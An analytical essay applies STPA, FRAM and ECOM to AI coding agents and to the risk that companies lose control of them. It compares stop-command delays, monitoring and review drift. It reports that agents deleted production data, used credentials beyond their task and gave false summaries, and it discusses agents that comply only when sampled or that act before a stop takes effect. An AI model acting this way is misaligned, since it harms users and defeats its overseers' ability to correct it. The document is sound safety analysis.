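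Analysts can rerun an agent in a copy of its situation, which they cannot do with a human operator. Instead of asking what the agent believes, they can ask which information changes what it does, so the first assumption is less damaging to STAMP than it seems. However, reruns only cover situations that someone thinks of testing, and an agent may behave differently if something in the copy shows that it is a test.

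Hollnagel's construct may be the better concept here because it includes what a controller looks for. A log of an agent's commands can show this more completely than an interview can show it for a pilot. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not read the storage provider's documentation before acting, and a log could confirm that without any theory of what the model believed.

The user's process model of the agent can also be wrong, and most of the prompts that Barrett and colleagues list under process models concern such errors. Developers may have trained the AI towards a slightly different goal from the one they meant, or the AI may have learned a different goal from the one they rewarded. The AI may appear weaker in tests than it is. The environment may change after testing, so that the user's experience no longer applies. Users cannot check most of these possibilities directly and have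 to rely on what the developer found.

### Reports that the agent writes itself

Both models rely on feedback. A speedometer is useful to a driver because the car's wheels determine the reading. When an agent changes a program, writes a test for the change, runs the test and summarises the result, all the user's feedback comes through the agent, which is the process being controlled. The agent produced the summary as well as the code, so the summary can be wrong for the same reasons.

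The summary can mislead unintentionally. For example, an agent that lacks the documentation on backups can give a confident wrong answer about rollback. Barrett and colleagues also consider the harder case of an agent that can predict which conversations the controllers will sample and complies with its instructions only in those.

Random sampling removes that possibility but finds rare errors slowly. Suppose the agent leaves 10,000 conversations unflagged and two of them contain a threat. A controller who reads 100 at random has about a 2 per cent chance of finding at least one. The controller would need to read nearly 7,800 for a 95 per cent chance, which removes most of the reason for having the agent. The controller's second source of feedback, information about threats from elsewhere, is therefore more valuable than its place in the diagram suggests, because the agent does not produce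 it.

Designers of agent systems can add independent checks, much as designers of aircraft brakes can compare wheel speed with a separate measurement of motion. The database can keep a log that the agent cannot edit, a separate machine can run the tests, and the user can open the rollback page without asking the agent whether rollback works. Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known more about such systems, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

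This assumption is easier to check in STAMP than in the nested-loop models, because an analyst can follow each feedback arrow and see whether it passes through the agent. An ECOM diagram has no place to mark who wrote an observation or who may overrule whom, so the analyst would have to add both.

### Goals that the partners may not share

Treating a user and an agent as one unit makes most sense when they have broadly the same goal. Woltjer and colleagues could treat two pilots and an autopilot as one system because all three served the same flight. Lemkin and the Replit agent arguably both served the app, but fake data can make an app look finished, and an agent working towards that appearance has a different goal from a user who wants a working app.

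An analyst can keep treating the user and the agent as one joint system and record the conflict as a failure on the targeting layer. This works for a misunderstanding the user can correct with a clearer request. If the agent keeps producing fake results after several corrections, it is more accurate to model the user and the agent as separate systems that disturb each other, like the two pilots who each expected the other to give way. ECOM has no rule for when to switch from one model to the other.

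STAMP does not require shared goals. A constraint on access to live data applies whether the agent is helpful, confused or pursuing something else. Barrett and colleagues include prompts for cases where an AI ignores some of its objectives, ranks them differently or has additional objectives of its own.

STAMP has a different difficulty. The controller with authority may understand the process less well than the agent. In the chat-monitoring case, the controller requires the agent to flag every conversation containing a certain term. The agent's experience indicates that this would swamp the human officers with false alarms, so it stops flagging the term. The controller notices and forces the agent to resume, which makes missing a real threat more likely.

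Safety-II treats this as the kind of adjustment that makes work succeed, while STAMP treats it as a control action the agent has not carried out. Both descriptions are right, but the real fault is that the agent told no one. If it had flagged the conversations as told and reported that the officers would be overwhelmed, the controller could have withdrawn the rule. Designers can ask for an agent that may object to an instruction but not quietly depart from it. The drawback is that some harmful instructions will stand until a person reads the objection.

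### A structure that changes while it runs

Analysts draw both kinds of diagram before or after the work, with a fixed set of parts, but an AI agent can start other agents, called sub-agents, and give each a piece of the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to modernise a program during a freeze on its database. If the agent starts five sub-agents and one of these starts two more, there are eight agents, but the user's diagram shows only one.

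A sub-agent receives the freeze instruction only if the agent above it passes it on. If each handover has an independent 95 per cent chance of preserving the instruction, at least one of the seven sub-agents would be working without it in about 30 per cent of jobs (1 − 0.95⁷). A database that rejects all changes applies the freeze to every agent, including those that nobody expected.

An STPA analyst can handle part of this by drawing one box to represent any sub-agent and treating "start a sub-agent" as a control action. It could be unsafe to start one with wider permissions than its parent, or to start so many that nobody can review their work. The team extensions of STPA already include groups whose membership and chain of command change. However, the analyst cannot list every combination in advance, because the agent chooses how many sub-agents to start.

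The change affects ECOM's layers less, because they describe activities rather than who performs them. Tracking, regulating, monitoring and setting goals are still necessary whether there is one agent or eight. But if each sub-agent monitors only its own piece, the joint system can lose track of the whole program even when all eight work well, and the diagram would still look complete.

The structure can also change without any new agents. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume using a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane explained that the company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed deletions, and the provider's system required no confirmation. No one drawing the control structure beforehand would have put an arrow from the agent to the company's backups. An analyst can look for such arrows by listing the credentials the agent could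 find and everything each one permits, regardless of its intended use.

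## One company's coding agent modelled in both frameworks

The users in the Replit and PocketOS cases learned how their controls fitted together only after an agent had deleted their data. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* analyses the controls on an imaginary developer's coding agent in advance. It applies STPA and FRAM to the company, as well as STECA, which found control actions with no named owner. It does not use ECOM, but an analyst can describe the same work in ECOM's layers and compare the two descriptions.

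The researchers define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, a company with a working stop button can still lose control if nobody presses it soon enough.

Analysts at SaferAI and elsewhere have estimated the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks by splitting an attack into steps and giving each step a probability. The researchers decided against this method for loss of control because there is no accepted way to divide it into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred from which to estimate a frequency, and tests of whether a model would attempt it are immature. They also rejected fault trees, because those trace an accident to broken parts.

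The imaginary company is fairly careful. It limits how much data can leave its network and requires several people to approve access to its most sensitive assets. AI monitors read the logs of the agents' sessions. People normally review the agents' code before it is merged into the shared codebase, and approve any command not on a permitted list. Some agents run in sandboxes. The researchers took these measures mainly from documents by Anthropic and OpenAI and added a few reasonable assumptions. They then looked for hazards that remain despite these measures.

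### Three controllers and a codebase

The STPA begins with six losses, including stolen intellectual property (L-1), lost revenue, and loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code (L-6). All six are losses to the company, so the list excludes harm to society at large, such as loss of life.

The control structure has safety and security oversight at the top, followed by the software engineer, the agent and the codebase. The researchers examined seven control actions.

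| Controller | Acts on | Control actions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety oversight | Agent | Stop a running agent; replace its output with a trusted model's answer |
| Engineer | Agent | Stop a running agent; give it instructions in the chat; change its permissions |
| Agent | Codebase | Write code; run commands on the computer |

This is much simpler than the structure in their STECA analysis, which has 15 controllers. The safety oversight box now contains the AI monitors, the program that filters their alerts and the people who read the remaining alerts. This makes the drawing easier to read, but it cannot show one of the researchers' own hazards, H-3, in which only automated parts handle critical feedback before it reaches a person.

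The table also has no control action for approving a code change, although the company relies on human review and hazard H-2 is that AI-written code enters the codebase without an effective independent check. It has no action by safety oversight towards the engineer either. The researchers say they cover only some of the unsafe control actions a full analysis would produce. Someone continuing their work could start with the reviewer and add an entry such as "Reviewer approves the agent's change before the monitor's risk score arrives [H-2]".

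### From a hazard to a late stop command

Hazard H-6 is that the agent works faster than the people and systems overseeing it can detect a problem and intervene. The researchers derive three constraints from each hazard. For H-6, the company must keep oversight faster than the agent. If oversight falls behind, the company must notice and slow the agent down or hold back its output. If losses have already occurred, the company must stop the agent, audit everything it did in the meantime, repair the damage and change the design before the agent resumes.

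As written, the constraint that oversight must be faster compares a delay with a "velocity". These have different units, so an engineer could not test a design against the constraint. The testable version compares the time oversight takes with the time the harm takes.

The researchers identify the unsafe control action by checking safety oversight's stop command against the four types. Oversight might fail to stop an agent that is producing harmful output, stop one that is working normally, or stop an agent too late, after the harmful output exists. The researchers label the last case UCA-4.3a. They have no entry for the fourth type, wrong duration, which makes sense because the command takes effect once.

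The researchers trace the late stop command to three hazards: excessive permissions, code that enters without a proper check, and safeguards that do not match what the model can do. They do not link it to H-6, the hazard about lateness, which appears in their table only beside the agent's own actions, such as writing code after someone has cancelled the task. This looks like an oversight. STPA depends on these links, so an analyst who searched the table for ways to reduce H-6 would miss the stop command.

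For the fourth step, the researchers list 35 general types of loss scenario and link four of them to the late stop command. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| Loss scenario | What delays the command | Example |
|---|---|---|
| GLS-3 | The team sees the need to stop the agent, but its procedure for deciding takes too long | Two managers must agree and one is asleep |
| GLS-11 | The signal exists but waits in a queue or gets lost | The alert sits behind 40 others |
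| GLS-16 | Routine data buries the signal | The harmful command is one of thousands in the log |
| GLS-27 | Automated systems have already used the harmful output | Other programs have installed the faulty code |

As with the stalled car ferries, nothing has to break in any of these cases.

If a signal gets buried, as in the third scenario, this probably happens in the automated filters that discard most of what the AI monitors flag. The control structure does not show these filters. What remains after filtering should not overwhelm anyone. OpenAI reported about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in five months, or roughly seven a day, and Anthropic described a process that passes about 30 summaries a week to people.

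Two other scenarios, which the researchers list under different entries, would also make a stop command late or useless. Safety oversight may have to ask another team to carry out the command. The agent may also have started other processes that keep running after it stops, as a coding agent with sub-agents easily could.

### The delay arithmetic

A stop command prevents a harm only if everything before it takes less time than the harm does:

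detection + decision + action < time to harm

Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and autonomous, automated, and manual control systems*, point out that people largely choose when to perceive, decide and act in self-paced work, whereas a fast process sets those times for them. Someone overseeing a coding agent is usually in the second situation, because they can't decide anything until an alert arrives.

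OpenAI's account of monitoring its own coding agents puts the delay before a person reviews a flagged session at about 30 minutes. If the agent takes one action every 10 seconds, it takes 180 actions in that time. If the team then needs ten minutes to decide and one minute to carry out the stop, the total is 41 minutes and 246 actions. The rate is only illustrative, since a real agent may wait minutes for a test to finish and then make several edits in a few seconds.

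The count also depends on when the 30 minutes start. They run from the end of an "interaction", not from the harmful action. If an interaction is a single exchange within a longer job, 180 is about right, but if it is the whole job, the delay can be far longer. For example, if an engineer starts a run at 22.00, the agent does something harmful at 23.00 and the run ends at 2.00, a person sees the alert at 2.30, three and a half hours after the harm. By then the agent has taken 1,080 further actions and finished, so the stop command has no effect.

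The list of permitted commands and the sandbox act immediately, and in the most autonomous runs the company uses either a sandbox or a program that blocks risky actions. The arithmetic therefore applies only to harm that gets past these barriers. How much harm gets past them is unclear because, according to the published material the researchers used, nobody has evaluated the sandboxes and blocking programs for autonomous runs against the company's own list of risks.

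Designers can also satisfy the inequality by slowing the harmful action rather than speeding up the human response. Suppose an agent tries to copy 500 gigabytes of confidential files out of the company at 5 gigabytes a minute. The copy takes 100 minutes, so a stop after 41 minutes interrupts it, but 205 gigabytes have already left. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 1 gigabyte a minute, only 41 gigabytes have left by then. A traffic limit doesn't help against a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

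Under the researchers' constraint, the company can either slow the agent or hold its output when oversight is too slow. Slowing the agent limits harm that builds up over many actions, but not harm from a single destructive command. To keep the agent to ten actions in 41 minutes, the company would have to limit it to one every four minutes, and a job of 20 actions would then take about 80 minutes instead of three.

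Holding output does protect against a single command, but it slows the job. If each of the 20 actions needs the result of the one before and waits 30 minutes for review, the job takes ten hours. If the company holds only the two actions that are hard to undo, the job takes a little over an hour. The second design is better, provided someone can identify beforehand which actions are hard to undo.

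The company could instead let the AI monitor stop agents by itself, which removes most of the delay. The researchers' list of loss scenarios shows the risks of doing so. A stop can interrupt a task after it deletes an old table but before it creates the new one, leaving the company with neither. Staff who see too many false alarms may stop taking real ones seriously. If the company runs 5,000 sessions a day and the monitor wrongly stops one in 500, ten engineers a day lose their work.

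### The same work in ECOM's layers

Nobody seems to have published an ECOM analysis of a coding agent, so the one below is new, and no one has checked it against recordings of engineers at work. It adapts the scheme Woltjer and colleagues used for cockpits. The joint cognitive system consists of the engineer, the agent and their tools. Safety oversight is outside this system because its purpose includes stopping the work that the engineer and agent are trying to finish.

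In the example, a company program produces sales reports too slowly. In the supervised session, the engineer sits with the agent for an hour and reads its messages as they come. In the unattended run, the engineer writes the request in the evening and returns eight hours later.

| ECOM layer | The work on this layer | Supervised session | Unattended run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Deciding what "fast enough" means, what the agent must not touch, and whether to carry on | Engineer | Engineer before the start, then nobody by design |
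| Monitoring | Planning the steps, following progress, deciding who does which part | Engineer and agent | Agent |
| Regulating | Choosing the next file or command, running a test, following coding rules | Agent, with the engineer's approval for some steps | Agent, within its permissions |
| Tracking | Making the edit, reading the error message, correcting the edit | Agent | Agent |

In the supervised session, results can quickly reach the outer layers. Suppose the agent finds that the reports are slow because the program rechecks each user's access rights for every line, and proposes checking them once a day. The engineer refuses because the company sometimes withdraws a person's access at an hour's notice. An observation from the regulating layer has led the engineer to add a condition to the targeting layer that speed must not weaken access control.

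In the unattended run, the agent finds the same thing at midnight, when there is no engineer to refuse. The agent still has to decide whether speed or prompt withdrawal of access comes first, and it does so by choosing a daily check and going on to the next step. The plan for the run leaves the targeting layer empty, but in practice the agent does the targeting whenever it reaches a question the engineer did not foresee, and it may not flag the choice as more than a technical detail.

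Lundberg and Johansson distinguish control by continuously enforcing constraints, as in steering, from control by placing a process inside a structure that limits it. They associate the first with COCOM and ECOM and the second with Rasmussen's work, and argue that many real tasks fall between the two. In the supervised session, the engineer steers. Before an unattended run, the engineer instead has to build a structure out of the request, the permissions and the tests. This is feedforward control, and it works only for situations the engineer anticipated.

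Using ECOM to check whether goals reach the inner layers also reveals a feature of long runs that the STPA entries omit. An agent can keep only a limited amount of text in view. When a session grows too long, the system may replace the earlier part with a summary, and the researchers' sources acknowledge that this loses information. An engineer may write "do not change the access rules" in the opening request, and a summary made four hours later may omit it. The agent's inner loops then continue without a condition that was supposed to govern them. A permission setting that prevents the agent from editing the access rules would still apply after any number of summaries.

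Supervision is often less thorough in practice than the table suggests. In the FRAM part of their paper, the researchers describe developers who approve the agent's steps reflexively because the agent is fast and each check doesn't seem worth the effort. They quote Anthropic's remark that its developers "often auto-approve some code changes and simple commands". If the engineer approves 100 steps in an hour and reads five of them, the session resembles the unattended run. Approval also belongs to the regulating layer, so an engineer who is busy approving commands may have no attention left for the plan, the layer where a person's knowledge of the company is most useful.

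An analyst using ECOM would therefore bring the engineer back when the plan or the goal changes, rather than add approvals for every command or once an hour. The basis for this advice is that the better airline crews in Woltjer and colleagues' study moved often and regularly between layers. It is a guess by analogy, since the evidence comes from pilots in a simulator, and an agent may not recognise that its plan has changed in a way the engineer would care about.

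The idea is easy to test on agents, because their logs record every step. In the A330 experiment, Woltjer and colleagues measured how the crews' activity was split between action and planning in the five minutes before the final choice of airport. Actions made up 38 per cent for the crews that landed in Amsterdam and 12 per cent for those that landed in Brussels. Researchers could measure the same split in agent sessions, count the steps between returns to the goal, and compare sessions that ended well with sessions that needed repair. At one action every ten seconds, the eight-hour run has up to 2,880 steps between the engineer's first and second looks.

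### Ordinary work that weakens the controls

The researchers used FRAM to model a different problem, in which every control works as designed and the company still loses control over the course of months. They describe the work as six functions and focus on four: the engineer developing software with the agent, the agent writing and running code, the process that reviews and integrates the code, and the monitoring of the agent's sessions. The other two supply the computing infrastructure and the policies.

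The integration step must combine the engineer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the review rules and the monitor's risk score into one decision to accept or reject the code. The policy function sets conditions for all four other functions. Monitoring runs after the session, so the risk score may arrive after the reviewer has accepted the code.

The researchers derive four patterns from these connections. In one, correlated drift, many small, sensible adjustments all loosen the controls. Managers grant exceptions to permissions, analysts delete alert rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers have more code to review in the same number of hours. If weekly changes grow from 100 to 300 while reviewers still have 50 hours a week, the review time per change falls from 30 minutes to 10.

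The danger is that the controls weaken together. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI reviewer, a human reviewer and a monitor each miss one harmful change in ten, independently of each other. One in 1,000 then gets past all three. If drift raises each miss rate to three in ten, 27 in 1,000 get past. If the three also come to miss the same changes, the number could approach 300 in 1,000. Looking at each control separately therefore underestimates the effect of drift.

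When the company replaces its model overnight, the people and programs that monitor it still have thresholds suited to the old one. For example, an alert rule might flag agents that try a forbidden command repeatedly, while the new model tries once and then finds another route. The researchers note that this mismatch could happen when a new model becomes available inside the company before testing is complete.

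Agent-written baselines develop because the agent reads the codebase it helps to write. Suppose it wrongly assumes that an empty list of permitted users gives everyone access. It writes a function and a test that both rely on this assumption. A month later, the agent reads the test while working on another program and repeats the assumption there. New code is then consistent with the existing tests, so a reviewer who compares the two finds nothing unusual.

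In the remaining pattern, the agent's explanation anchors the reviewer. The explanation arrives with the code, so the reviewer reads that a security check was redundant and then looks at the code without it. The researchers argue that this affects careful reviewers too, because they are confirming the agent's account rather than forming their own. A company could try having some reviewers read the code before the explanation, and measure any benefit by planting known faults in a sample of changes and comparing how many each group finds.

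These FRAM findings do not automatically carry over to ECOM. FRAM's monitoring function is a separate process that examines sessions after they end, while ECOM's monitoring layer is the part of the work where the engineer or the agent keeps track of the plan. The agent's single FRAM function, writing and running code, covers activities on at least three ECOM layers. An ECOM analyst could describe one session in which a reviewer accepted an explanation too easily, but ECOM has no way to add up a year of such sessions.

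Standard FRAM treats technical functions as steady and human ones as variable. The researchers had to depart from this because an AI agent varies as much as a person does and works at machine speed. They also discarded two patterns. In one, the agent leaked information through side effects, which seemed unrealistic given the company's safeguards. The other was ordinary software maintenance. Reporting the discarded patterns makes the remaining four more credible, since it shows that the researchers did not keep everything the method produced.

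### How much the analyses can support

Working from public documents limits the FRAM analysis most, because FRAM describes work as people actually do it, and the researchers had only descriptions of how companies intend it to be done. Nobody has shown that correlated drift or anchored review occurs in any AI company, or how strong either would be. The researchers present all their findings as candidates for a company to check against its own records. They do not rank the findings, because that would require incident and workload figures that no company publishes.

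The control structure also depends on the analysts' judgement, and theirs leaves out the action for approving code. If it had included the reviewer, an STPA analyst would have examined the same decision that FRAM identified as the point where everything meets, and the two methods might look less complementary than they do in the paper.

The researchers used a language model for the STPA as well. One instance generated about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers checked, and another sorted them into the general types. A reviewer can judge a listed scenario much more easily than notice a missing one. If both instances were copies of the same model, they probably shared blind spots. The researchers raise the same concern about an AI reviewer checking an AI agent's code.

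*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools of this kind. Its controllers include the language model, the program that validates the model's output, the step that releases the report and the engineer on call. The hazards include an unlogged request to the model, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report released with unresolved errors. Because of these hazards, the list of loss scenarios for the stop command cannot serve as evidence that no others exist, though all four are plausible without any help from a model.

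The two analyses also assume good faith to different degrees. FRAM explains harm as the result of people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions, so the four patterns do not cover an agent that deliberately works around its monitors. The STPA list does include some of these cases, such as an agent that detects the stop command and acts quickly before it takes effect. The ECOM description would need redrawing if the agent were not trying to do the engineer's task.

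The table compares the STAMP and ECOM descriptions for each party. "Developer" means the teams that train the model and build the agent's controls, including safety oversight, and "operator" means the engineer who uses the agent. The recommendations are inferences from the two descriptions, and no company has tried them all together.

| Party | Model | Shows | Omits | Would recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
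| Company | STAMP | A slow procedure for deciding can make a working stop command useless | How workload and exceptions grow over the months | Let the person on duty stop an agent without asking anyone |
| Company | ECOM | Little, unless the analyst widens the joint system to include managers | Who may change a policy | Limit how long a run may go on before a person reconsiders its goal |
| Developer | STAMP | Which alerts, permissions and commands each constraint depends on | How fast each loop runs, until someone adds the figures | Measure the time from alert to stop, and hold commands that are hard to undo |
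| Developer | ECOM | Which activities leave the engineer when the agent works alone | Which of these changes could cause a loss | Restate the engineer's limits to the agent whenever the system summarises a session |
| Operator | STAMP | When an instruction, a change of permissions or a stop comes too late | How approving commands competes with thinking about the plan | Remove unneeded permissions before the run starts |
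| Operator | ECOM | An engineer can approve every command and still lose track of the goal | Which commands are dangerous | Ask for the engineer's attention when the plan changes, with fewer routine approvals |
| Agent | STAMP | The agent is a controller of the code and a process that others must control | How the agent moves between planning and doing | Restrict what it can reach, and keep logs that it cannot edit |
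| Agent | ECOM | The agent settles goals that the engineer left open | Whether it has the authority to settle them | Have it report such choices separately from technical details |
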